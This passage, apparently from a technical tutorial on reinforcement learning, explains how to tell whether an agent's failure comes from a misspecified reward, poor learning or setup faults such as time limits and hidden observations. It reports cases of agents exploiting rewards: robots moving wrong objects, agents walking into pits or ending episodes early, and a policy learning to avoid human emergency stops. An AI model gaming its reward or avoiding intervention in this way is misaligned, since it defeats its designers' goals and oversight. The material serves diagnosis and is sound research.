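Success with a small shortfall is the best result, but a high success rate can still hide a problem. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robots that learn from a reward model, which scores camera footage of their work. As training went on, the robots completed the task more often, but they also moved the wrong object more often. The training method penalises moving far from the initial policy, so under the best policy, each outcome's frequency is proportional to its initial frequency times the exponential of its reward. Suppose a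 robot initially succeeds in 20% of episodes, moves the wrong object in 10% and achieves nothing in 70%, with rewards of 2, 1.2 and 0. The new weights are 0.2e², 0.1e^1.2 and 0.7, so success rises to 59% and wrong-object failures to 13%, while episodes that achieve nothing fall to 28%. If only some starting scenes contain a second object, success rates for each start would show where the problem lies.

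The earlier comparison with an efficient successful policy from the same start is a better way to separate small shortfalls from large ones than a fixed percentage. If the failing policy earns less than the successful one, it could have raised its return by doing the task.

### Two agents in the same pit

*Q-Learning Lab*, the teaching tool mentioned earlier, illustrates both faults. The agent starts in the top left corner of a 5 × 5 grid and should reach the bottom right corner, eight steps away. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and every other step gives −0.1, with γ = 0.95. Two pits also end the episode. Entering one normally gives −10, but students can edit this number.

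Ekkachai Jueng, the tool's developer, changed the pit reward to +5 and then to +20. Ten agents with different random seeds learned under each reward:

| Pit reward | Return for walking to the nearest pit | Return for walking to the goal | Optimal policy ends in | Trained agents end in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | The goal | A pit, 10 out of 10 |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | A pit | A pit, 10 out of 10 |

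With a pit reward of 20, the agents do what the reward encourages, and their shortfall is zero. With a pit reward of 5, their shortfall is 2.38. The pit is closer than the goal and ends the episode, so the agents rarely learn what the goal is worth. Jueng reports initially misreading this case as reward hacking. The agents shared an exploration method as well as a reward, so the agreement between all ten seeds, which makes that mistake easy to make, doesn't show that the reward was the cause.

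The pit reward at which the optimal policy changes is easy to calculate. The nearest pit is four steps away, so a pit reward of R gives a return of

−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) + 0.95³ × R = −0.2853 + 0.8574R

This equals 6.38 when R = 7.774, the threshold that Jueng found numerically. Just below that threshold, the size of the shortfall is misleading. With R = 7.5, the reward still makes the goal the better choice, but an agent that walks into the pit earns 6.15, less than 4% below the optimum. That policy is not optimal, though a designer might reasonably want a wider margin.

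The threshold also depends on the starting position. From the top right corner, the goal is four steps away and the nearest pit is two, and entering the pit is optimal only when R is above 8.83. With R = 8, the best policy walks into a pit from the top left corner (6.57 against 6.38 for the goal) but reaches the goal from the top right (8.29 against 7.50 for the pit). Testing only from the top right corner would not reveal the problem with the reward.

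### Computing the optimal policy or training a challenger

In a task as small as this one, the tester can compute the optimal policy, run it from the failing start and apply the success measure. If the optimal policy also fails, the reward or the setup is at fault. If it succeeds, the trained policy gets less return than it could. The calculation has to use the environment's time limit, discount and action limits.

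When several actions tie for optimal, *Q-Learning Lab* counts any of them as correct. By that standard, agents trained for 50,000 episodes under the original rewards were right in 98.5% of states on average, and their errors were in states they rarely visited. A tie between a policy that succeeds and one that fails is more serious, because the reward is at fault if any optimal policy fails. In the boat race, completing laps and stepping on and off one arrow are both optimal, so a program that returns a single optimal policy may happen to return the one that completes laps, which would hide the fault.

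In larger tasks, a second agent can stand in for the optimal policy. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi et al., 2026) trains a "challenger" on the logs from testing an agent, then runs both from the same starts. If the challenger earns more reward, the original agent falls short of optimal by at least the difference. This holds only if the policy and the environment are deterministic, since otherwise the challenger might just have been lucky. With the best of three training methods, two-hour searches found an average of about 2,500 cases in each of five tasks where the challenger earned more.

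A challenger can win in many cases without being better overall. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, the challengers averaged −84.2, worse than the original agent's −81.3, but still won in about 5,450 cases per search. Many of these cases may be unimportant, because He and colleagues counted any difference in return, however small. The cases also overlap heavily. In mountain car, about 3,750 cases fell into only 58 cells of a grid over the start states.

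The method assumes the written reward is correct, so it can show that the agent falls short under that reward but not that the reward is wrong. A challenger's failure to beat the agent also doesn't show that the agent is near-optimal, contrary to the researchers' argument, because the challenger learns from the agent's own episodes. In the grid with a pit reward of 5, every training episode ended in a pit, so a challenger trained on those episodes would have no data about the goal.

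### Scoring a known good trajectory

The tester can also record a person or a hand-written controller doing the task well from the failing start, then add up the episode's rewards under the written formula. If this episode earns more than the policy did, the policy's shortfall is at least the difference. If it earns less, the formula gives a higher total to a failure than to a success. In the pit world, scoring the eight-step walk to the goal separates the two cases. The walk earns 6.38 under both rewards, which is more than the agents earned with a pit reward of 5 and less than they earned with 20.

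This test also works before training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* applied it to nine published rewards by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crashing car a higher return.

A reward can pass this comparison and still tolerate too much risk. To measure that, the paper finds the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and parking have equal returns:

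return when parked = p × return of a successful trip + (1 − p) × return of a crash

In the example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe trip returns 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. Driving and parking have the same expected return when the probability of a safe trip is p = 50/60, so driving is better as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. Under all nine published rewards, driving is at least as good as parking even at the paper's rough estimate of the crash rate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

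A heavier crash penalty could teach an agent to stay parked, since that may be its best option until it has learned to drive. This is a possible defence of these rewards, but the paper argues that the reward should define the task and that designers can solve the learning problem separately, for example by raising the penalty gradually to its true value. Changing the reward to keep the agent from staying parked hides the learning problem and misspecifies the reward.

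To test a suspected loophole, the paper suggests removing the unwanted behaviour from the bad episode, changing as little else as possible, and comparing the returns of the original and edited episodes. If the original earns more, the reward probably encourages that behaviour.

The good episode should again be efficient and begin in the same state as the bad one. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) finds that the returns of expert policies vary widely, because from some starting states even an expert can only recover from a failure. An expert's low return from such a state is therefore a poor comparison for a learner's high return from a better one. The good episode must also stay within the agent's action limits. If the environment is random, the tester needs an average over several episodes, since one success might be luck.

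Doing all this by hand is difficult in complicated tasks, as *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes about driving. *PROF* (2025) automates part of it. It sets a threshold from the returns of expert demonstrations, then measures the share of other recorded episodes and the share of noisy copies of a demonstration whose returns fall below it. A reward's score is the average of the two shares. *PROF* adds no noise to the last step of each copy, because changing that step could turn a success into a failure or the reverse.

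*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) likewise prefers ranking many episodes to training a policy on the reward, partly because training takes a lot of computation. It also argues that a trained policy shows only the behaviour the reward ranks highest. But that behaviour matters most for finding misspecification. A reward that ranks recorded episodes well may still have an exploit that a well-trained agent would find, because the episodes may not include it.

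### Retraining from the failing start

If an agent fails from an initial state where few of its training episodes began, the tester can use the same reward to train a copy that begins many episodes there. If return and success both improve, lack of practice was at least part of the problem. If return improves but the copy still fails, it has become better at earning reward without doing the task, which is evidence that the reward is misspecified.

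If neither improves, the result is inconclusive. In the pit world, more practice from the failing start would not help because every episode already begins there. Starting some episodes next to the goal would be a better test. Even training specifically from a given start can produce poor results, as it did for the *Amidar* agent on boards with enemies removed.

The learning algorithm can greatly affect performance. *FARL* (Jin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models design the observations, rewards and training settings for a task. In one task, an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach an exit. With the observations, reward and exploration method held fixed, changing the algorithm and settings raised the completion rate at 300,000 steps from 20% to 100%. Someone who had tried only the weaker algorithm and settings could easily have blamed the reward.

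The length of training matters too. One of their designs reached the exit in 79.9% of episodes after 75,000 steps but in only 5.2% after 300,000. Another rose from 8.0% to 99.5% by 150,000 steps. A retraining test should therefore use several seeds and report the whole learning curve.

Retraining also can't help if the learning code has a bug. Zhang, Song and colleagues, in *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software*, check for bugs using random linear systems that have a known stabilising controller. The controller provides a Lyapunov function, which the researchers build into the reward. They train an agent on each system and check whether its actions make the function decrease. If too few agents pass, they report a bug. On a benchmark with equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, 94.6% of the programs the test flagged were faulty, averaged over its settings, so failing it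 is good evidence of a bug. But it caught only 55.7% of the faulty programs, so passing it is weak evidence that the code is correct.

### Comparing starts whose results must be related

Metamorphic tests are useful when the tester can't compute the optimum or provide a good episode, but does know how the results from two starts should compare. The idea comes from software engineering. A program that calculates sines, for example, should give the same answer for x and π − x. If the answers differ, the tester can tell that the program has a bug without knowing the correct value.

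Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to trained policies in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*. If a policy succeeds from a hard start but fails from an easier one, the failure was avoidable. They call one start easier than another if every policy for the harder start can be matched by one for the easier start that succeeds whenever it does, given the same random events. In a driving game, removing a car from the road makes a start easier because the agent could make the same moves as before.

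Write P for the policy's probability of failure and P* for the lowest probability any policy can achieve. If the policy fails more often from the easier start, then

P*(easier) ≤ P*(harder) ≤ P(harder) < P(easier)

The first step follows from the definition of "easier", the second follows from the definition of P*, and the last is the test result. Together they prove that the policy fails from the easier start more often than necessary.

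The researchers tested this on the driving game, a lunar lander given more height above the ground, and a two-legged walker given smoother terrain. The driving game was simple enough for an exact calculation, which found an average of 588.7 bugs per run, while their method found 553.2. They estimated each failure probability from 50 runs and compared each state with up to 500 variants, so some of the reported bugs may be due to chance. In the lander game, at least half of the failures they examined were unavoidable, so a simple count of failures would have greatly exaggerated the policy's faults.

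A faster version runs the policy from both starts with the same random seed and reports a bug if the policy succeeds only from the harder one. A decision that fails with one seed may still be the right one on average, but in the lander game the fuller test confirmed 98% of the bugs this version reported. Eniser and colleagues recommend small changes to the start. A policy that can handle a hard start will usually handle a much easier one too, so large changes reveal few bugs.

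A wrong reward can cause an avoidable failure even when the policy is learned perfectly. Consider the grid world where the pit reward is 20. If walls replace both pits, the optimal policy walks to the goal and earns 6.38. Restoring the pits leaves that route open, so the task is no harder, but the optimal policy now walks into a pit and earns 16.86. By the test above, this failure is a bug, and its cause is the reward.

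Comparing returns as well as failures separates the two causes. Suppose the best possible return from the easier start is at least as high as from the harder one. If the policy earns less from the easier start, its return there is below the best possible by at least the difference between its two returns, which is evidence of poor learning. In the grid world, the return rises as success disappears, which is evidence that the reward is wrong.

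### When "easier" is a mistaken assumption

Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, a tool for testing trained policies, applied this method to cart-pole and found over 100 bugs. To make a start easier, they reduced the pole's angle from vertical. This ignores how fast the pole is moving, so the new start may not be easier.

Suppose a CartPole episode starts with the cart at rest and the pole leaning 0.2 radians to the left but swinging to the right at 2.5 radians per second. Under Gymnasium's default settings, pushing the cart to the right stops the pole close to upright after about eight steps. If the pole starts upright with the same velocity, it passes the 12° limit after about six steps, even if the cart is pushed to the right at every step. No policy can succeed from this second start, although the pole's initial angle is smaller, so failure there is not evidence of a wrong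 reward or a poorly learned policy.

Cart-pole has no randomness once an episode has begun. In such tasks, all solvable starts are equally easy under the definition from Eniser and colleagues, so a reported bug is real if any policy could have succeeded from the failing start. One successful episode by another controller from that start confirms the bug. Without that check, a broken metamorphic relation makes a fault likely but not certain, as *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) also describes for metamorphic testing in general.

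For some tasks, a program can work out which starts are easier. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) does this for classical planning problems, which come with an explicit list of states and moves. It uses simulation relations, in which one state can match every move available from another and keep matching the moves that follow. The tester then doesn't have to rely on intuition, but a physics simulator doesn't usually provide such a list.

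### Mirror-image starts

Symmetry provides a stricter relation, because mirror-image starts should be equally difficult. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) added small random changes to a pendulum policy's torques and fitted a simple model of what raised or lowered the return. They found that the policy violated this symmetry. It earned a higher return when the rod started at the bottom right and swung clockwise than when it started at the bottom left and swung anticlockwise. Training sampled starts uniformly, so neither side had an advantage.

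The pendulum's reward depends only on the squares of the angle, velocity and torque, so it stays the same if all three change sign. The physics is symmetrical too. For any policy, one can therefore build a mirror-image policy that earns the same return from the mirror-image start, so

v*(θ, θ̇) = v*(−θ, −θ̇)

If the trained policy earns 20 points less when it starts on the left than on the right, it falls at least 20 points short of the best possible return from the left. Mirroring its behaviour on the right would recover those points under the same reward, so the difference between the sides is a learning failure. The reward could still be wrong in a way that affects both sides equally, for example by penalising torque too heavily, and this test wouldn't detect it.

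The argument depends on the code being as symmetrical as the formula. Suppose a programmer measured the angle from 0 to 2π instead of from −π to π. A rod 0.1 radians from upright would lose 0.01 points per step on one side and (2π − 0.1)², or about 38, on the other. To rule this out, the tester can run the original policy from the original start and the mirror-image policy from the mirror-image start. If the two returns differ by more than rounding error, the reward code or the simulator is asymmetrical.

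Training more agents with different seeds is another check. If the bias comes from chance during learning, some agents should favour the left and others the right. Ten agents would then all favour the same side only about 0.2% of the time, so that result would suggest an asymmetry in something they share.

Kekić and colleagues describe a second policy, which often failed to hold the rod upright. It let the rod tip over in one direction and then drove it through a full turn to recover. Their model predicted that shifting the torque the other way near the end of the episode would raise the return. This change would also keep the rod upright, so the reward fits the task here. The policy just hadn't learned to balance well enough.

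### Stating the diagnosis as a prediction

More than one explanation can fit the results of these tests. For example, a robot hand may touch an object but rarely move it to the target. The reward may be given for approaching the object but not for holding it, or the observations may make it hard to learn where the target is. Jin and colleagues require their system to predict what each repair would change. If the reward is at fault, a new reward should make the hand hold the object for longer. If the observations are at fault, new observations should produce more movement towards the target.

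In one experiment, the hand often lifted the object but failed to carry it. The system proposed that a simpler set of observations would help, and removed seven of the 111 inputs while keeping the reward, algorithm, training budget and seeds the same. The hand then carried the object successfully in 38.44% of episodes, compared with 60.11% with all the inputs. The predicted improvement didn't appear, although three training runs per version, with large differences between runs, don't prove that the simpler version was worse. Without any change to the reward, new settings for the learning algorithm later raised final success to 90.89% with the simpler inputs and 97.11% with the full set.

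A prediction about the reward also depends on the reward reaching the learning algorithm. Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) checked this in *LocusRL* for agents that play Connect Four. In some experiments, extra rewards for moves came from a stored table of language-model scores. Only 34% to 43% of the lookups during training found an entry, and the agents got no extra reward for the rest. Poor results would therefore be weak evidence about the quality of the scores.

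Reversing the sign of a reward is a simple way to test whether it has any effect. In a separate experiment, Luan and colleagues kept the reward for the result of the game and added a rule-based reward for individual moves. Agents won 46.7% of their games with the added reward, 2.8% with its sign reversed and 57.2% without it. The added reward clearly influenced learning, but there was no evidence that it helped. It is less certain that it did harm, because agents trained with one of the three seeds won the same number of games with it as without it.

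Differences between seeds can be large enough to reverse a diagnosis. When the researchers added the language model's reward to another type of agent, the effect over seven new training seeds ranged from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 17. Performance improved with two seeds, got worse with two and stayed the same with three, and the average change was −0.24 points. A tester who had trained only one agent could have concluded that the reward was very good, very bad or irrelevant.

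## Checking time limits, observations and the simulator

A change to the setup can affect an agent as much as a new reward does. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, took simulated robot tasks whose designers had carefully tuned the whole setup. They undid one design choice at a time, retrained the agent, and scored it in a version of the task without any of the tuning:

| Design choice undone | Robot hand | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
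|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Frequent reward signals | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Processed actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Processed observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Ending failed episodes early | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Varied start states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |

For the humanoid, going back to a sparse reward hurt performance less than undoing the choice of actions, observations or termination rule. Undoing a choice doesn't always hurt performance, though. The four-legged robot did slightly better when it trained from a single start state.

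Setup faults often leave recognisable patterns in the return profile. To confirm a fault, the tester changes only the suspected part of the setup, keeps the reward the same, and retrains.

### When the agent can't see the time left

If an episode ends after a fixed number of steps, the return still available from a state depends on how many steps are left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a car in a slow queue. The car moves forward one slot with probability 0.5 if it stays in the queue and 0.8 if it overtakes, but overtaking also causes a crash with probability 0.1. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

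When the agent is one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking is the better action. With two steps left, the agent should stay in the queue and overtake only if that fails. Staying first succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, compared with 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 for overtaking first. The optimal value of this slot is therefore 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95 with one, two or three steps left. An agent that sees only its position has to learn a single value and a single rule for all these cases.

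Pardo and colleagues trained an agent with this handicap in a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, standing still is free, and the episode ends after three steps. The agent used Q-learning, which updates the value of a cell from the estimated value of the next one. A third of the moves were the last of their episode, so away from the goals the learned values satisfied

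value = −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × value of the next cell

The value is 49 in the cell next to the larger goal, and the formula gives 31.3, 19.7 and 12.0 for cells two, three and four steps away. The agent can't reach the goal in time from four steps away, but because that start seems to be worth 12, it sets off and loses 3 points. It would have lost nothing by standing still.

The undiscounted returns for starts one to four steps from the larger goal are 49, 48, 47 and −3. The optimal return also drops sharply for starts more than three steps away, but only to 0, so the shortfall of 3, rather than the drop itself, suggests that the agent can't observe how much time remains. Adding the remaining time to its observations tests this. When Pardo and colleagues did so, the agent learned to stand still wherever both goals were out of reach.

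In some tasks the best action changes with time. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for jumping but then loses 1 point for every remaining step. It should jump only on the last step. If it can't see the time and episodes last three steps or more, its best policy is never to jump.

A policy that observes the time can also learn behaviour that the designer didn't want. A one-legged hopping robot, trained in 300-step episodes and whose observations included the time, learned to dive forward at the end to gain extra distance. The dive is correct if the task really lasts 300 steps, but it is a failure if the robot is supposed to keep hopping indefinitely. The tester can expose this failure by running the policy past the training limit.

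### Confusing a time-out with the end of the task

Often the time limit isn't part of the task, and the designer uses it only to give the agent more varied experience. The distinction between termination and truncation then affects how the learning algorithm updates its estimate of a state's value. It moves the estimate towards a target:

target after a true termination = r

target after any other step, including a time-out = r + γ · v(next state)

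Using the first formula for time-outs as well distorts the estimates. Suppose a good policy can balance a pole forever, with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99. Its true value is 100. If one visit in every T ends in a time-out and the algorithm treats this as termination, the estimate settles at 1/(1 − γ(1 − 1/T)), which is 83.5 for a limit of 500 steps and 33.6 for a limit of 50. The agent acts as if it had a shorter planning horizon, so it does worst from starts where the largest rewards take a long time to reach.

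In the grid with two goals, the mislabelled time-outs made the agent head for the nearest goal. With the correct target, it learned to head for the larger one, which is the best policy when there is no time limit. This fault therefore shows up as worse performance from starting points near the smaller goal, when performance is measured without the time limit. Pardo and colleagues also trained the hopping robot on episodes of only 200 steps with the correct target, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, made the same correction with a different algorithm, and the gains were largest for the two robots whose episodes most often reached the time limit.

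The same mistake can occur when a person interrupts the agent. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert can trigger an emergency stop. When the algorithm treated these stops as terminations, the policy learned to avoid them above all else and its success rate collapsed, even with the added reward set to zero everywhere. The paper fixes this by ending the episode but still counting the estimated value of the next state.

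Time limits can also distort the tester's own measurements. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes "truncation bias", which arises when an evaluator assumes a robot that ran out of time would never have reached its goal. This makes distant starts look like failures. Running those episodes for longer shows whether the policy was only slow.

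For discounted returns, one can calculate how many extra steps to run. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the missing part of the return by r_max · γᵏ/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible absolute reward and k is the number of extra steps. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, 459 extra steps reduce the possible error to less than 1 point.

### When it pays to end the episode

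An agent may end an episode on purpose if every further step has a negative reward. For example, suppose a corridor has cells numbered 1 to 11, with a pit just beyond cell 1 and the goal just beyond cell 11. Each step gives a reward of −1, falling into the pit ends the episode without a further penalty, and rewards are not discounted. From cell 2, the pit is two steps away and the goal is ten, so the returns are −2 and −10. From cell x, the returns are −x for the pit and −(12 − x) for the goal. The optimal policy therefore walks into the pit from cells 1 to 5 and to the goal from cells 7 to 11, and the two options are tied at cell 6.

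If the agent always walked to the goal, the profile would rise steadily from −11 in cell 1 to −1 in cell 11. Instead it is symmetrical, with returns of −1 at both ends. Short episodes with high returns but no success indicate this fault.

A penalty of C for falling into the pit reduces the number of cells from which the pit gives a higher return than the goal. With C = 4, the pit is still better from cells 1 to 3. The penalty must exceed 10 to make the goal better from every cell. To confirm the diagnosis without adding a penalty, the tester can stop the pit from ending the episode, keep subtracting 1 point per step until the time limit, and retrain the agent. If the limit is long and the agent then walks to the goal, early termination was the cause.

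*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general version of this for an ideal agent that knows its environment. If all rewards are negative and bounded, the agent takes an action that is certain to end its existence whenever one is available. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ending is the worst possible outcome. The agent gets zero reward after the end, which is better than a negative total but worse than a positive one. Adding the same number to every reward is therefore harmless when all episodes have the same length, but can reverse the agent's behaviour when it can end episodes early.

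Some learning algorithms have a built-in bias toward short or long episodes. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from demonstrations or human feedback, includes a pair of tasks to detect this. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm with this bias does well in one task and badly in the other, so testing it on only one could make it look competent.

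Designers often add a bonus for every time step that a robot stays upright, but too large a bonus can keep it from walking. Reda and colleagues trained a two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per time step and compared the results without counting the bonus. A bonus of 1 worked best. With no bonus, the robot tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5, it balanced on the spot and never took a step. A robot that only balances like this would get a high return from every start that it can balance from, but would travel almost no distance.

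### Starts that look the same to the agent

Hidden information can force an agent to take the same action from different starts, as in the earlier corridor example. Suppose the agent in that four-cell corridor can see only whether there is a door directly to its left or right. It can recognise cells 1 and 4, but cells 2 and 3 look identical. If it learns to go left when it sees no door, its returns from cells 1 to 4 are −1, −1.9, −2.71 and −1, with a shortfall of 0.81 from cell 3. If it learns to go right, the shortfall is from cell 2 instead. Choosing left or right with equal probability gives −2.64 from both cells, which is worse on average than always going the same way.

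Training several agents helps reveal this fault. Some will have the shortfall in cell 2 and others in cell 3, but none will do well from both. Bad luck in learning can also make different agents fall short in different cells, so this pattern is only suggestive. The test is to add the missing variable to the observations and retrain. If hidden information was the cause, the retrained agent should have no shortfall from either cell. If the missing variable is velocity, giving the agent its last few observations may be enough, because it can work out the velocity from the change in position.

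Agents can sometimes infer a variable that the designer leaves out of their observations. When Reda and colleagues removed information about which parts of the robot were touching the ground, the four-legged Ant robot, which has six contact points, did worse. Three robots with one, two and four contact points did as well as before, presumably because they could infer enough from the remaining observations. Redundant information can still speed up learning. A humanoid learned faster when its observations included joint positions as well as joint angles, but its final performance was the same.

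Observations can also be inconsistent with the reward. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, the coding tool Codex generated a task in which the Ant robot has to run forward. The robot observes its velocity relative to its own body, but it is rewarded for moving in a fixed direction in the world. The generated design doesn't specify how to convert between the two. If the robot runs straight ahead at 1 metre per second, its observed forward velocity is always 1 m/s, but its velocity in the rewarded direction is 1 m/s if it faces that way, 0.5 m/s if it has turned by 60° and 0 if it has turned by 90°.

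How performance varies with the starting direction depends on how the code fills this gap. If the reward uses the world direction but the agent can't tell which way it faces, the return falls as the starting direction turns away from the target. If the reward mistakenly uses the body's velocity, the return is the same for every starting direction, but the distance travelled towards the target still falls. Both problems might go unnoticed if the robot always starts facing the target.

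Termination rules can conflict with the reward too. In one generated humanoid task, the robot loses reward if its body is lower than 1.10 metres, and the episode ends if its body drops below 0.85 metres or if anything other than a foot touches something with a force above 10 newtons. A robot that stumbles and puts out a hand therefore has little chance to learn how to recover. In some tasks where a robot arm lifts an object, the reward depends on the object's height relative to its starting position, but the episode ends if its absolute height falls below a limit. The limit is −0.05, 0.25 or 0.32 in different versions, and is not set relative to the height of the table. An object that starts below the limit would end the episode almost immediately, so a plot of episode length against starting height would reveal the fault.

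On the Ant task, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that ran without errors in nine of ten trials, but none of the ten produced a successful policy. Codex with GPT-5.2 wrote code that ran without errors in eight trials and produced successful policies in four. Code that runs without errors is therefore poor evidence that the reward, observations and termination rules fit together.

### Start states that are too similar

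Reda and colleagues measured how much a narrow start distribution limits a policy. Their simulated robots normally begin with joint angles close to zero. They widened the start distribution to a fraction κ of each joint's full range, and compared agents trained on the same range with agents trained only on the narrowest one. The average returns for the two-legged walker, over ten training runs, were:

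| Range of start angles (κ) | Trained on the same range | Trained on the narrowest range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,459 | 2,459 |
| 0.3 | 2,359 | 644 |
| 0.5 | 1,793 | 199 |
| 0.7 | 1,256 | 61 |
| 1 | 585 | 10 |

At κ = 0.3, the agents that had practised on these starts lost only 4% of their return, while the others lost 74%. So the starts were not much harder, and the narrow training caused most of the loss. At κ = 1, even the agents that had practised scored only 585. Some of the starts may be very difficult, or it may be difficult to learn from such a wide range.

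A return that falls steadily with distance from the training starts is typical of this fault, and retraining on a wider range of starts tests for it. The effect depends on the robot. HalfCheetah, a running robot, scored 2,118 on the widest range after narrow training and 2,002 after wide training. Reda and colleagues suggest that it settles into similar positions after landing, so the differences between starts soon disappear.

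### Acting too often or too rarely

The setup also determines how often the agent chooses an action, which designers can reduce by repeating each action for several simulator steps. If the agent acts too rarely, it can't correct mistakes in time. If it acts too often, each action has little effect and a fixed discount factor covers less physical time.

In cart-pole, the agent can only push left or right at full force. Suppose each push lasts six simulator steps instead of one, with Gymnasium's other settings left at their defaults. From an upright, motionless start, the pole reaches about 5° by the end of the first push. Pushing the other way slows the pole but doesn't stop it from passing the 12° limit on step 11. No policy can do better, although this start is one of the easiest when the agent can act at every step. An optimal value computed with six-step pushes would show no shortfall,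 so the tester needs to compare the optimal values, or trained agents, at two control frequencies.

The best control frequency varies between robots. Reda and colleagues found that the walker and the hopper learned best when they chose a new action at every step. The Ant did best with each action repeated twice, and the humanoid with three or four repeats, while HalfCheetah was not particularly sensitive to the frequency. The agents updated their networks once per action, so those that acted less often learned from fewer updates, and part of the difference may come from this rather than from the control frequency.

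### Jagged profiles and chaotic dynamics

Chaotic dynamics can make a return profile jagged, because small differences between neighbouring starts grow quickly. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures this growth:

distance after t steps ≈ e^(λt) × initial distance

Nearby episodes converge if λ is negative and move apart exponentially if it is positive. If λ is positive and the motion stays within a bounded region, the system is typically chaotic. The maximal exponent describes the direction in which the distance grows fastest.

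Whether this makes the return jagged depends on the discount. A difference that grows by a factor of e^λ per step shrinks by a factor of γ in the return, so its total effect is proportional to

1 + γe^λ + (γe^λ)² + …

This sum is finite only if γe^λ is below 1, that is, if λ is below −ln γ. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.01. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) prove in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that below the threshold, if the dynamics, policy and reward vary smoothly enough, a small change in the initial state changes the return at most in proportion. Above it, the return may change much more abruptly. They prove a similar result for changes to the policy's parameters, so chaotic dynamics can also make training harder.

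One of their examples shows how abrupt the change can be. The state is a number between −1 and 1, the policy multiplies it by a constant at each step until it reaches the edge, and the cost at each step is its distance from zero. If the constant is 2, λ is ln 2, or 0.69. A state that starts at exactly 0 stays there, so its total cost is 0. A state that starts at 0.000001 reaches the edge after 20 steps, and with γ = 0.99 its total cost is 82.7 out of a possible 100. With γ = 0.4, the threshold rises to 0.92, above λ, and the total cost from the same starting state is only about 0.000005. This system isn't chaotic, and its profile has a single sharp dip in cost at 0. In a chaotic system, such abrupt changes can occur throughout the profile.

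Several studies have measured which tasks are sensitive in this way. Ramesh and Ravindran (2022), in *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found negative exponents for a two-link arm reaching for a target (−0.005), a pendulum (−0.081) and a cart-pole swing-up (−0.162). The exponents were positive for a cart with two poles (0.324), Acrobot (0.427), a three-link Acrobot (0.623) and a cart with three poles (0.810). They calculated these values in continuous time, so only the signs are directly comparable with a per-step threshold. Wang and colleagues similarly found that the return varied smoothly with the policy's parameters for the pendulum but not for Acrobot. For the hopping robot, it was smooth with γ = 0.8 and very rough with γ = 0.99.

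The exponent depends on the policy as well as the task. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) tested three learning algorithms on seven tasks. None of the tasks had a positive exponent when the controller did nothing. On the simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, two of the algorithms produced policies with negative exponents, while the third, Dreamer V3, produced exponents between 0.015 and 0.033. On the walking and running tasks, all three produced positive exponents. Dreamer V3's walking policy had an exponent of 0.161, which means the distance between nearby episodes doubles about every four steps. In one case, changing the initial angle of the walker's body by 0.0005° noticeably changed the total reward.

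Chaotic movement doesn't always make the return jagged. Under Dreamer V3's policies for the simple tasks, the system moved unpredictably but stayed in high-reward states, and small changes to the starting state had little lasting effect on the reward. Wang and colleagues also note that a constant reward gives a smooth return whatever the dynamics. A cart-pole profile, with 1 point for every step, could therefore be flat even if the cart moves very differently from one start to another.

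To check whether the dynamics explain a jagged profile, the tester can recalculate the returns from the same episodes with a lower discount. For an exponent of 0.161, the profile should become smooth when γ is below about 0.85. Jumps that remain at fixed places are more likely to come from a threshold in the reward or a termination rule. Retraining can provide further evidence. Young and Pugeault added a penalty for diverging predictions to Dreamer V3's training. On a standing task, this lowered the exponent from 0.169 to 0.065, while the average return changed only from 973 to 962. The reward was the same in both cases, so it did not cause the difference in sensitivity. Each version was trained only three times, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

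Averaging can make a jagged profile easier to interpret. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) proves that if the dynamics include suitable randomness, nearby starts can have similar distributions of returns even when individual episodes diverge. The guarantee doesn't apply to fully deterministic chaotic systems, where a tester can average over a small cluster of neighbouring starts, although this hides isolated failures.

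Agents can learn tasks with chaotic dynamics, so chaos alone doesn't explain failure. Rudd-Jones and colleagues trained agents on four chaotic systems, including two simulated fluid flows. PPO, a standard algorithm that chooses actions partly at random during training, learned about five times faster than the two other algorithms and achieved the highest return on three of the four systems.

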